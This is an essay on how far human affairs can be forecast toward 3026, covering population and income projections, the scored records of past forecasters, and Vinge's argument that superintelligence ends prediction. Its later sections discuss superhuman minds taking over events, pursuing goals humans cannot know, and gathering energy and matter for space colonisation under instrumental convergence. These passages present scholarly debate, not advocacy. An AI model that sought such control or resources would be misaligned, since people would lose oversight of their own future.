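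Uncertainty about the size of each generation relative to the last compounds in much the same way as uncertainty about a growth rate, but once per generation. With 30-year generations, a population would shrink to about 3% of its original size over a thousand years if each generation were 10% smaller than the last, and grow to about a hundred times its original size if each were 15% larger.

Raftery and Ševčíková (2023), in *Probabilistic population forecasting*, reviewed the UN's newer method of attaching probabilities to its population forecasts. They had also extended the method to 2300 for research on the social cost of carbon, the estimated harm in dollars from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Economists estimating that harm need projections two or three centuries ahead because carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long.

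The method simulates many possible paths for births, deaths and migration in each country and adds up the results. Rennert et al. (2021), who brought the carbon research together, report a median of 7.5 billion people in 2300, with a 90% range of 2.8 to 20.5 billion and a 98% range of 1.7 to 33.9 billion. The top of even the 90% range is more than seven times the bottom, compared with only about 1.3 times for the UN's latest 95% range for 2100.

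Part of that width comes from human judgement rather than past data. Nine demographers reviewed the first results and thought the range for fertility was too narrow. The lower end of the original 95% range for world fertility in 2300 was 1.66 children per woman, and the reviewers suggested 1.2. Raftery and Ševčíková widened the range by adding a worldwide random walk to fertility.

Rennert et al. note that their 98% range agrees surprisingly well with the UN's scenarios from 2004. This is weaker support than it seems because the methods partly differed, and the UN reached its extremes by assuming that fertility would be high everywhere or low everywhere. Other demographers have got quite different ranges. Rennert et al. mention one set of scenarios from 1997 that gives between 4.3 and about 9 billion people in 2300, and another from 2013 that gives anything from zero to 86 billion.

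Nobody in this work projects population to 3026, but a rough calculation shows how wide the range could be. The 90% range for 2300 extends a factor of about 2.7 above and below the central figure. Suppose the central figure stays at 7.5 billion. If the margin, measured on a logarithmic scale, widens with the square root of time, the range for 3026 is about 1.1 to 50 billion people. If it widens in proportion to time, the range is about 200 million to 270 billion. If the population starts returning to a stable level, the range could stay close to that for 2300.

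Even the widest of these ranges supports a coarse forecast, though not a precise one. If the logarithm of the population follows a bell curve, there is about a 98% chance of more than 100 million people in 3026, but only a 2% to 3% chance of between 7 and 8 billion. The 98% assumes that the model keeps working for a thousand years, and it includes no separate allowance for extinction or for people settling other planets.

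### Income in 2300

Income is harder to project than population because it has no obvious replacement level to settle at. Müller and colleagues estimate that world income per person will grow by 2.0% a year over the next century, which would make people more than seven times as rich. Their 67% range is 1.1% to 3.0% a year, so income could multiply by between about three and twenty.

They find that, across the 113 countries, the 67% range for the average growth rate has an average width of 2.7 percentage points over 50 years but only 2.2 points over 100 years, because good and bad decades partly cancel. The range for the level of income still widens, since the remaining uncertainty has twice as long to compound. At those widths, the top of the income range is about four times the bottom after 50 years and about nine times after 100.

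Müller and colleagues also tested the model by using only data up to 1977, 1987 or 1997 and forecasting the next 20 to 40 years. The forecasts made from 1977 were too optimistic about individual countries, with roughly half of the results falling in the lowest quarter of the predicted range. The forecasts from 1987 and 1997 did reasonably well. There are not enough data to run the same test at 100 years. The records also contain very little information about how much the world's long-run growth rate varies, so the economists had to start with an assumption about it, and changing that assumption changed the width of their forecasts.

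Rennert et al. extended this model to 2300. They removed some of the most extreme simulated paths, with average growth below about −1% or above about 5% a year, because no country on record has kept up such rates for so long. They also interviewed ten economists about future growth and gave their answers more weight at longer horizons. From 2200 on, the range for growth in the rich countries comes entirely from the economists' answers.

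Most of the economists expected growth to be slower than in the past hundred years. Their combined 98% range for long-run growth was −0.6% to 4.4% a year. If growth averaged the lowest or highest rate in that range from 2020 to 2300, income per person would be less than a fifth of its 2020 level or about 170,000 times that level.

Even this range deliberately leaves out some possibilities. One economist's answers allowed for events that would end global civilisation, and Rennert et al. excluded them, explaining that such events were outside the scope of the survey, did not fit the assumptions of US policy analysis and distorted the combined results. That may be sensible for setting the price of carbon, but it removes one of the outcomes that matter most in a thousand-year forecast.

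### When growth itself changes

Statistical projections usually assume that the future will vary in roughly the ways the past did, an assumption that failed badly over two million years of economic growth. The economist Robin Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to estimates of world output over that time. Three periods of steady exponential growth, which he called hunting, farming and industry, described the estimates well. Output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each period, and each new period's growth was about a hundred times faster than the last.

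A forecaster in the year 1026 would have had no sign of the third period. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a post from 1998, Hanson put the present doubling time of the world economy at 15 years. A growth mode a hundred times slower doubles output in about 1,500 years, so a forecaster who extended it would have expected output to grow about 1.6 times by 2026. Even with the random-walk margin from the table, her 95% range would have stopped at about 5.5 times, whereas industry has multiplied output a few hundred times.

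Hanson suggested in 1998 that another change might come within about 50 years and bring a doubling time between one month and four years. In the later paper he said the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time measured in days. If the next mode also multiplied output by only a few hundred, it would end after eight or nine doublings. At one doubling a month, that would take less than a year. A thousand-year forecast might then have to cover several changes of mode, and nobody has data on the later modes.

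The evidence for the pattern is thin. With three modes, there are only two changes between modes to learn from, and estimates of prehistoric output depend on guesses about population size. An essay from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, notes that Hanson relied mainly on numbers compiled by the economist Brad De Long. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out that the same history could reflect continuous acceleration, with no distinct modes.

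A forecaster can take the possibility of a change seriously without accepting Hanson's curves. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* argues that growth has sped up greatly over history and that people who don't understand why should give some probability to it speeding up again. It also describes economic models in which AI replaces human labour and growth explodes, because more capital produces more output, which pays for still more capital.

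The probability of another change in the mode of growth is hard to estimate. Two changes in two million years give a rate of 0.01% per century, which makes another within a thousand years very unlikely. But both changes came in roughly the last 10,000 years, and counting only that period gives a rate of 2% per century, or about an 18% chance of at least one change by 3026. A model's 95% range that holds only while the present mode of growth lasts would then have about a 78% chance of containing the true value. If Hanson is right that a new mode could well begin this century, that chance is much lower.

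## What the record of past forecasts shows

To learn how fast forecasts of human affairs go wrong, someone has to compare old forecasts with what happened, because formulas alone are not enough. The psychologist Philip Tetlock did this for politics and economics. In the late twentieth century he asked specialists for probabilities on questions such as whether a country's economic growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same over the next five years. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

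Each expert answered questions about four countries, two inside her field and two outside it. Every question had a fixed list of answers, so Tetlock knew how well random guessing, his "dart-throwing chimp", would do. With three possible answers, a random guess is right a third of the time.

Many people remember the book as showing that the experts did no better than the chimp. Long Now, a foundation that promotes long-term thinking, summarised it that way and added that ordinary people who follow the news routinely beat the pundits. Tarsney is more careful. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, he cites Tetlock for the claim that well-qualified experts do little better than chance in some contexts, and he counts this as a reason for pessimism about predicting the far future.

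Tetlock thinks critics have exaggerated how badly the experts did. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), he and three co-authors explain that the book showed specialists struggling to beat experts from other fields, not that experts were no better than chimps. On changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators, the specialists also had trouble beating a simple rule that assumes things will keep happening as often as they did before.

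The book also contains almost no evidence about long horizons. Its "long-term" forecasts mostly looked three to five years ahead, because only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due by 2005. Accuracy declined toward chance at five years, but when Muehlhauser checked the scores, he found a smaller decline than he had assumed from hearing the claim repeated. Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project, which identified unusually accurate "superforecasters", mostly used questions that resolved within six months.

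### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock had also asked small groups of forecasters some questions with horizons of 10 and 25 years, and the last of the 25-year outcomes became known in 2022. One set of questions was about whether particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and back the declaration with a test. The other was about whether particular borders would change, by secession, force or negotiation.

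Tetlock and colleagues chose these topics to give the forecasters a chance of succeeding. Nuclear status and borders change slowly, and scholars know something about what makes them change. The researchers left out countries, such as Iceland, that nobody expects to build nuclear weapons. Within 25 years, five of the 42 nuclear questions and nine of the 40 border questions had resolved as "yes". The five nuclear questions did so because India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998 and North Korea did in 2006.

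The experts forecast the spread of nuclear weapons well, with an average Brier penalty of 0.034 over all three horizons, compared with 0.057 for the other forecasters. At 10 and 25 years they clearly beat a rule that always predicts no change. They also beat a rule that gives every country the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in 1988 or 1997. The experts were doing more than raising alarms about their own subject, since when they gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the non-experts.

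Specialists forecast borders no better than other educated people did. The specialists' average penalty was 0.097 and the others' was 0.092, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Both groups still beat the rule based on the true frequency of change, so their border forecasts contained some information.

The study was small. Thirteen people took part in 1988, of whom only 4 counted as nuclear experts, and 34 took part in 1997, of whom only 11 did. They spent about a minute on each country and answered on a scale with steps of 10 percentage points, and 65% of all their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues describe the questions as easy and the period as placid, and claim only to have shown that some skill is possible in forecasts 25 years ahead.

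In 1997 the nuclear experts gave an average probability of 11% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, and the non-experts gave 18%. No one did, so the experts scored better. A nuclear war in the first ten years would have reversed that result, giving the experts an average penalty of 0.85 on this question and the non-experts 0.73. A good record on ordinary events is therefore weak evidence of skill at forecasting rare catastrophes, which have many more chances to happen over a thousand years. The experts also gave a 40% probability of a nuclear war within a hundred years, and the non-experts gave 42%. If no such war happens, no one can score those forecasts until 2097.

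The forecasters also tended to underestimate how quickly small risks add up, a mistake that would matter much more over longer periods. Most people who gave an event at least a 10% chance of happening within five years did not raise their estimates enough for 10 and 25 years. The nuclear experts came closest to getting this right.

### A hundred innovations by the year 2000

Unlike Tetlock's experts, who answered questions that someone else had written, futurists choose their own questions, usually about technology. The most respected book of this kind was *The Year 2000* (1967), by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. It lists 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century.

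*Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes Richard Albright's 2002 test of the book's list of forecasts. Eight judges with backgrounds in science and industry rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), and Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better. About 45% passed. The judges gave their best ratings to forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, the use of computers throughout business, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers. Forecasts of human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining were among the worst rated.

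Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would "probably agree with about 90–95 per cent" of these estimates. Muehlhauser considers a milder reading but takes the sentence to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 to come true. The book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, to which Kahn and Wiener give odds equivalent to probabilities between 17% and 83%, so he reasons that the items on the main list must have had probabilities above 83%.

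If they had given each item 90%, their average Brier penalty would have been about 0.45. Someone who knew nothing and gave every item 50% would have had a penalty of 0.25. On this reading, relying on the list at its stated confidence was worse than having no list, even though nearly half of the forecasts came true.

Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, thinks critics confuse overconfidence with an inability to make interesting predictions that have a reasonable chance of being right. Past futurists were overconfident, but that doesn't prove they lacked this ability. The distinction is fair, and it suggests that a reader could have made good use of the 1967 list by ignoring the confidence attached to it. But she would have had to know how much less confident to be, and nobody in 1967 could have told her.

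On Albright's scale, a forecast could also count as inaccurate when only its timing was wrong, because a rating of 3 meant that the innovation had not happened yet but still might. *Futurism's Track Record* similarly describes futurists in general as far better at judging what would become technically feasible than how soon, and as having little ability to predict the social consequences. This is one reader's impression after tracking down many old predictions, not the result of a systematic survey.

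### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. A common reply was that people who predict the distant future have always done badly. In 2022 he commissioned Arb Research to test this claim against the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century. They were famous for their stories, so choosing them did not bias the sample toward people known for correct predictions.

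Arb excluded fiction and searched 475 files of essays, books and interviews, about a third of the three men's nonfiction. Contractors scored each prediction about technology or its effects as right, wrong, or ambiguous. The table covers predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. Karnofsky leaves ambiguous predictions out of his percentages, and the last column counts them as wrong.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right without ambiguous cases | Share right if ambiguous cases count as wrong |
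|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though people would be planning a manned expedition. He also expected people to use their phone screens to read documents and study photographs. He was wrong about vehicles that hover a foot or two above the road. Arb's scorers also rated how surprising each prediction would have been at the time. Of the predictions they rated most surprising, Asimov got 10 of 21 right, Clarke 14 of 24, and Heinlein 1 of 17.

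Karnofsky concludes that the overall record is "fine". He admits that no benchmark separates fine from bad, and that others might judge the same predictions differently.

A strict scorer can reach a much harsher verdict from the same texts, partly by counting the near misses in the table as misses. Vague wording matters more. Some of the passages that Arb scored as right state only that something "may well" happen, which would have been true whether or not it did. Safe predictions, such as Heinlein's that nobody would invent time travel, also raise the total. If a writer's hits are mostly safe and his misses mostly bold, his percentage is no guide to how far to trust his next bold prediction.

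Scorers can also be too harsh. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner", and Arb marked this as wrong. A reader of Karnofsky's article on the forum LessWrong objected that people were in orbit 12 years after the forecast, so Heinlein was wrong only if he meant ordinary passengers rather than astronauts.

Using a language model to score predictions doesn't remove the problem. In *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report*, Spicer had a model extract and score predictions from a single newspaper article by Asimov. Ten of them matched predictions in Arb's set, and the model gave seven of those the same score as Arb. But the model's scores were generally harsher than Arb's, and Spicer had adjusted his instructions several times to bring them closer, so some of the agreement came from those adjustments.

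Karnofsky argues that forecasts about advanced AI deserve more trust than these past forecasts, because researchers have spent thousands of hours on them, weighed counterarguments and stated probabilities, while the novelists were mostly guessing. That extra care should help, but Kahn and Wiener drew on five years of work at the Hudson Institute and got about 45% of their predictions right, much the same as Asimov and Clarke. The lists of predictions differ too much for a real comparison, but there is no sign in the scores that this much work made a large difference.

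### Why old forecasts teach so little

Karnofsky reports that other studies of old forecasts found success rates of 76% and 37%, but adds that such figures are hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were. The main finding of Muehlhauser's 2019 survey was that we can learn little from the historical record about how accurate long-range forecasts are.

Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. A forecaster in 1967 predicted that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over in 2000. Researchers whom Muehlhauser commissioned to score such forecasts found two sources for the true figure, but the sources disagreed substantially, and one counted people from the age of 15. Over a thousand years, the agencies that measure a quantity may disappear, and perhaps the quantity itself will too.

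Past forecasters also rarely stated how confident they were. Someone who gets half of her predictions right has done badly if she was 90% sure of each one and well if she was 50% sure. Words such as "possibly" and "likely" don't help much, because people use them to mean very different probabilities.

Muehlhauser also found that old forecasts usually lack a baseline. Nobody in 1967 asked a sample of ordinary educated people which of Kahn and Wiener's innovations they expected by 2000, so we can't tell whether the 45% shows special skill or whether most people would have done as well. Tetlock's nuclear study is more informative than any of the futurists' scores, largely because it included such comparisons.

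As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the best-known long-range studies ever went back to check them. Forecasters who expect no one to check their work have little reason to take care, so the record of past forecasts may understate how well careful people can forecast. It may also overstate this, because futurists who choose their own questions can choose easy ones.

Because of these obstacles, neither sceptics nor defenders of long-range forecasting can prove their case by citing past failures or successes, unless someone collected both by a fair rule. Muehlhauser notes that most arguments he had seen on the subject were lists of examples chosen to suit the conclusion.

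David Rhys Bernard and Eva Vivalt take up the same question in "What Are the Prospects of Forecasting the Far Future?", a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*. *Bridging Data and Humanity*, an entry in an essay competition about the book, describes them as sceptical. According to this essay, they argue that historical data lose relevance as the horizon grows, that feedback loops make the effects of small changes hard to trace, and that some important events have no precedent. They also warn that a forecaster can fit a model so closely to the past that it misses disruptive events.

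The essay replies that machine learning can find patterns that older statistical methods miss. Its example is a model of solar power demand in the Nigerian state of Kano, which the essayist built and found more accurate than older methods. This may be true, but it doesn't answer the first objection, because a program that learns from past data is no better off than an economist when the data stop being relevant. The forecasts in question looked only about a decade ahead. The essay itself describes a community that turned down a solar project because people distrusted outside organisations, and no dataset had recorded that distrust.

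### How accuracy falls with the horizon

The best way to measure how accuracy declines with distance would be to ask the same people the same kinds of question at many horizons and wait for the answers. Data from Metaculus and PredictionBook, two websites where hobbyists make forecasts, approximate this for short horizons. niplav's *Range and Forecasting Accuracy* analysed about 45,000 forecasts from each site, made between a day and ten years before the answer was known.

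When niplav compared forecasts on the same question, the later ones were generally more accurate. When niplav pooled all the forecasts, horizon and accuracy were almost uncorrelated (0.02 on one site and −0.02 on the other). Questions with long horizons even received slightly more accurate forecasts, though on Metaculus the difference could easily be chance. People probably ask different things about the distant future, such as whether some unlikely event will happen within ten years, and "no" is usually a safe answer. A table of accuracy by horizon can therefore reflect the choice of questions more than the forecasters' foresight.

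Ray Kurzweil's predictions show a steeper decline in accuracy. Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist who has claimed 86% accuracy for himself, made one set of predictions about 2009 and another about 2019, both in 1999. Karnofsky reports that volunteers judged about as many of the 2009 predictions true or weakly true as false or weakly false. Among the 2019 predictions, the false ones outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one. That fits the idea that accuracy falls with time, but the 2019 predictions may also have been bolder.

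In Tetlock's study, the average Brier penalty rose by about 0.002 for each extra year of horizon on the nuclear questions and 0.005 on the border questions. Some of this rise reflects the greater chance of change over longer periods rather than a loss of skill. Only one of the 42 nuclear questions resolved as "yes" within five years, compared with five within 25. A forecaster who always gave those exact frequencies as her probabilities would have seen her penalty rise from about 0.02 to about 0.10.

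Such a line cannot keep rising for a thousand years. At 0.005 a year, the penalty on the border questions would reach about 5, but the worst possible Brier penalty is 1. On these questions, the penalty would probably eventually fall. Nine of 40 borders changed in 25 years. If borders kept changing at that rate, with each 25-year period independent of the last, more than 99.9% of them would change at least once in a thousand years. Anyone could then forecast that a border would change by 3026, but forecasting where it would run would be as hard as ever.

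Other curves also gave unreliable results when niplav used them to estimate the horizon at which forecasts become no better than random guesses. For all PredictionBook forecasts, one type of curve gave 18 years and another gave 75 days. When niplav compared Metaculus forecasts on the same question, the average estimate was 4.4 years with one curve and about 5 × 10²⁰ years with the other, which is billions of times the age of the universe. The curves differ mainly in what they assume about horizons for which niplav had no data.

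*The Promises and Pitfalls of Long-Term Forecasting*, written after the early results of a forecasting tournament, suggests that the participants' long-range answers "read more like opinion polls" than forecasts. That is a reasonable description of any probability estimate of a kind that nobody has a record of getting right, and equally of a confident claim that such estimates are worthless.

Nearly all the forecasts that anyone has scored looked less than a century ahead, and the best-designed study stops at 25 years. Sceptics who expect forecasting skill to vanish long before 3026 and defenders who expect some of it to survive are both extrapolating to a period 40 times as long as that study covered. Both are making thousand-year forecasts about how predictable human affairs are. To support them, they need reasons to think that a particular quantity will drift, settle down or break with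 its past.

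## The argument that superintelligence ends prediction

The arrival of superintelligence would be the most complete break with the past that anyone in this debate expects. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into the problem it poses for prediction when he tried to write a story about a character with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." In an account that LessWrong's *Vingean uncertainty* reproduces, Vinge concludes that extrapolation breaks down once it reaches minds greater than our own.

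Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, extended this lesson from fiction to forecasting. He wrote that more and more science-fiction writers "felt an opaque wall across the future". They could once set the unknowable millions of years away, but now their most careful extrapolations reached it soon. He called the transition the Singularity, by analogy with the places in mathematics and physics where a smooth, simple model fails. He later explained that he did not mean anything would become infinite.

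Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, the notes for a talk to the Long Now Foundation, wrote that events after the singularity are "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm". He added that this makes long-term thinking impractical, almost by definition.

His argument has four steps:

1. People will probably create minds much greater than their own, or become such minds.
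2. Those minds will then drive events.
3. Humans cannot model minds so much greater than their own.
4. Therefore humans cannot forecast what will happen after the transition.

In 1993 Vinge described several ways greater minds might arrive. Engineers might build an intelligent computer, a large network and its users might "wake up", people might merge closely with their machines, or biologists might improve the human brain. He thought governments could not prevent all of this even if they feared it, because each advance in automation gives whoever has it an economic or military advantage.

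Vinge's argument for the second step is about the speed of trial and error. Most animals adapt to new problems about as slowly as natural selection works. Humans can try out possibilities in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected machines that run such simulations much faster to bring another jump of the same kind.

The third step requires minds that differ from ours in kind. Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for a human-like mind that runs very fast, and "strong superhumanity" for one that differs more deeply from ours. He suggested that a dog's mind running at high speed for a thousand years would still not arrive at human insights. Strongly superhuman minds might copy and merge parts of themselves, and grow or shrink to suit a problem. If so, a forecaster could not even assume that the main actors in history would be separate individuals.

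Popper argued that forecasting fails because the forecaster would have to make future discoveries in advance. On Vinge's argument, she could fail even if she were given those discoveries, because she might not understand them or the aims of the minds that used them.

### Would superhuman minds run everything?

In 1998 Hanson organized *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* to get the idea properly examined. He invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did. Vinge replied to them, and an open discussion then ran for two weeks on an email list.

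Some critics doubted that superhuman minds would take over events as quickly or completely as Vinge expected. The philosopher Max More argued that a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, so it would mostly have to work at their pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved. More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, thought that most people would take no part in the transition and that those who did would still depend on the rest for physical power. Vinge replied that the new minds would probably soon have their own infrastructure.

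These are good reasons to doubt that the world would change within weeks, but they matter much less to a thousand-year forecast. More accepted that enormous improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries. If the transition began in 2100 and took 200 years, superhuman minds would still have more than 700 years to shape the world of 3026.

The physicist Michael Nielsen questioned whether superintelligent machines would want power. He pointed out that not all very intelligent people seek it; Richard Feynman, for example, never ran for president. Humans and bacteria can both be called the dominant species on Earth because they mostly occupy different niches. If superintelligent machines wanted a niche that humans barely use, large parts of human life could continue as predictably as before. Vinge found the comparison with bacteria plausible but worried that some lesser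 superhumans might stay behind in human territory.

Anders Sandberg doubted that any single group could use a new technology to dominate everyone else. The group would need to be far enough ahead to stop rivals from developing something similar, able to detect their attempts, and willing to act even if they hit back in desperation. The United States built nuclear weapons first but could not stop other countries from building them. Sandberg expected superintelligence to emerge in the same way, among competing groups with early prototypes. If he is right, a single superintelligence is less likely to rule, but several competing ones would still drive events, and the outcome would be no easier for humans to understand.

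### Goldfish, insects and people

Vinge compared humans facing superhuman minds to goldfish facing humans. Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they cannot think abstractly, whereas humans can. Theories of language and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express almost any claim, and far more restricted ones. Hanson thought humans were already general in this sense, so someone could explain even a very alien mind to them. Groups of people also understand and manage systems too complex for any one person.

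Another commenter, Damien Sullivan, made a similar comparison with computers. A computer with more memory can handle larger problems, but it does not differ from a smaller computer the way any computer differs from a wristwatch.

Vinge admitted that he had no decisive argument against Hanson, only intuitions. He had also come to take seriously the idea of a superhuman whose conscious mind was no deeper than a person's, but whose unconscious processing gave it extraordinarily good "intuition". Such a superhuman would be much easier to imagine than one with a deeper conscious mind.

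Hanson's reply doesn't show that people could forecast what a superintelligence will do. It suggests only that they could understand a superhuman plan if somebody explained it in enough detail, and nobody in 2026 will explain what a superintelligence will do in 2900. Forecasters would have to work out the plan themselves, which is harder, just as many students can follow a proof that they could never have found.

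When the argument continued by email (Finney, Hanson and colleagues 1998), the programmer Hal Finney asked whether insects are as helpless before humans as Vinge's comparison implies. Insects may understand nothing, but their instincts contain a working model of the world, and some of it applies to people. Butterflies avoid large animals, which is often a good response to a human. Lice and cockroaches have thrived alongside us. Finney concluded that humans might similarly be able to predict a few simple things about much greater minds.

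The comparison helps, but insects had millions of years to adapt to large animals before humans appeared, and humans have had no similar preparation for a superintelligence. An instinct to avoid large animals also doesn't protect a butterfly from insecticide.

### Unpredictability as a separate claim

Nick Bostrom objected that Vinge had combined three claims that could be true or false separately: that progress would become extremely fast, that superintelligence would arrive, and that the world afterwards would be unpredictable. Bostrom was not at all sure that the third followed from the other two. He called it a very strong claim because it means that no one can have knowledge of the later world, and he thought that including it in the definition created "a mental block".

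He also argued that if nobody could predict anything beyond the transition, nobody would have a reason to try to make it go well, because no one could tell what effects their actions would have. This is in tension with the claim in Vinge's essay that humans are free to set the initial conditions and make the outcome less hostile. But the argument doesn't show that the future is predictable, because Vinge could be right and people could have no way to steer it.

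Nielsen distinguished two further claims and rejected both. The first, which he called the "Incomprehensibility Hypothesis", is that nobody can make predictions beyond the arrival of dominant AI. The second, the "Defeatist Hypothesis", is that forecasting is pointless because new technology will make everything possible that physics allows. Like Bostrom, he treated predictability as a matter of degree. Before the 1996 American election, for example, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but people could reasonably give it a high probability.

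Nielsen argued against defeatism by pointing out that physicists and computer scientists keep learning what cannot be done. In 1982 two groups found that quantum mechanics rules out a device for copying unknown quantum states, using only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s. Computer scientists have proved that even a quantum computer cannot solve certain problems efficiently. If relativity is right that nothing can travel faster than light, nothing that leaves Earth from now on can be more than 1,000 light years away by the year 3026, in a galaxy about 100,000 light years across.

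Limits of this kind still allow an enormous range of possible societies. Nielsen was not sure that anyone could say much about political and economic institutions after the transition, and he noted that people already find those hard to forecast. His examples refute the claim that nobody can know anything about that world, but most thousand-year forecasts are about such institutions.

The novelist Bruce Sterling was bolder in his talk *The Singularity* (2004). He thought we could probably be sure that people after a Singularity would find most things in their lives banal, that further Singularities would follow on different schedules, and that death would continue. Vinge, however, had written that immortality might become achievable. Neither writer had evidence about such a world, and their disagreement about something as basic as death is a reason not to be sure what life there would be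 like.

### Vinge's retreat

After reading the comments, Vinge restated his position in a milder form. He wrote that superhuman intelligence appears plausible if technical progress continues for another few years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He called this claim "still very credible", but admitted that his intuition continued to favour the strong one.

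In *Singularity*, a post to the email list, Hanson (1998) accepted the milder wording and said the main disagreement was now about timing. He thought most thoughtful people would agree that descendants who kept improving their technology for a billion years might become very hard to imagine, but Vinge expected that much change within a few years of the first superhuman AI. Hanson took Vinge to be claiming that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors involved. He objected that progress had accelerated greatly over the past hundred thousand years while human brains stayed the same speed, and that computers had since become vastly faster without much increase in growth.

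Finney suggested that computers might so far have been too weak to matter, and that their effect might appear only above some threshold. When asked for an analysis, Vinge sent another version of his two sentences and a list of ways the transition might happen. Hanson gave up with "O.K. Uncle". He had decided that Vinge meant little more than that big changes would come with superhumans.

A thousand years falls between the few years Vinge had in mind and Hanson's billion. Even if Hanson is right that change would come far more slowly than Vinge thought, the world of 3026 could still be very hard to imagine.

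Vinge's strong claim can widen a forecast much more than his mild one. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that no transition happens by 3026, and in that case a 70% chance that people live permanently away from Earth. Under the strong claim, she can say nothing about the world after a transition, so her overall credence that people live permanently away from Earth could be anywhere from 14% to 94%. Under the mild claim, she might still be able to put the chance after a transition between 30% and 70%, which would put her overall credence between 38% and 70%, a wide but still meaningful range.

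Vinge told his critics that he could defend a weaker claim, but nine years later he returned to the stronger one with his comparison between the flatworm and opera.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, defended a strong version of this argument in his 1998 comment for Hanson's symposium. He wrote that little of life as we know it would survive the transition, and he answered the question of what life would be like afterwards with "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question. A decade later he described a kind of prediction that does not require understanding a greater mind in detail.

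Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, considers a chess game between Garry Kasparov and a weaker grandmaster. Yudkowsky cannot predict any of Kasparov's moves. He can only guess by looking for the best move himself, so he makes the same guess for both players. Yet he expects Kasparov to win, and this is a real prediction because many possible final positions would prove it wrong.

His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He doesn't know which way the car will turn at any junction, but he is confident it will reach the airport because he believes the friend wants him to catch his flight, can plan a route, and knows the city.

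The LessWrong page explains why nobody should expect to predict the moves of the chess computer Deep Blue. Anyone who always knew its next move could play as well as it did by making the same moves. The engineers who built it therefore gave up the ability to predict its moves, but they still knew that it would try to win.

*Vingean uncertainty* also describes an observer who assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible moves, and a second player, RandomBlue, that chooses its moves at random with those probabilities. The observer has the same expectations about either machine's next move, but she expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A surprising move from Deep Blue probably means that it has found something she missed, while one from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. Her forecast of the result depends on knowing how each machine chooses its moves, which her list of probabilities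 leaves out.

All of this undermines the claim that if we cannot model a superintelligence's thinking, we cannot forecast what will happen. But the chess example depends on knowing that the player wants to win, and a forecaster looking at 3026 does not know what a superintelligence will want.

Suppose a forecaster is 95% sure that a superintelligence will achieve whatever goal it has. If she knew the goal, she could be 95% sure of the outcome. If she considers ten goals equally likely and each leads to a different outcome, she can give each outcome only a 9.5% chance. If people live away from Earth in three of the ten outcomes, she can give that about a 30% chance. Greater intelligence would raise the 95% figure, but it would not reduce the number of goals she has to consider.

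Some predictions about a superintelligence hold for many possible goals. The LessWrong page imagines humans finding a giant alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables. They could work out that it moves energy efficiently without knowing what the energy is for. Nearly any ambitious goal requires energy and materials, an idea known as instrumental convergence. Bostrom made such a prediction in 1998, that a superintelligence would start a wave of space colonisation travelling at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

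A forecaster who accepts this reasoning can be fairly confident that machines will be working far from Earth in 3026 if the transition to superintelligence happens early enough. She learns much less about whether people will live there, because the machines would need energy but not necessarily people.

The chess comparison has two other weaknesses. Chess has fixed rules and a small board, whereas a superintelligence might find options that no human knew existed. And Kasparov's victory is predictable because his opponent is weaker. If two equally strong players meet, an observer can expect good play but cannot say who will win. Bostrom thought economic reasoning might predict some of the behaviour of competing superintelligences, but not which of them would win.

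### Bostrom's tracks

Bostrom suggested a way to narrow the list of goals a superintelligence might have. Humans will create the first superintelligence, so they should be able to influence its values. Once it has advanced technology, it will be highly able to make the world fit those values. A forecaster should therefore ask what the most influential people will value when humans build it.

He called this the track hypothesis. Each plausible set of values defines an attractor, a state that many different histories lead to and that is hard to leave. Here the attractor is a world that contains as much as possible of whatever those values favour. Once history is on a track toward one of these states, matter throughout the colonised region gradually takes the form that the values require.

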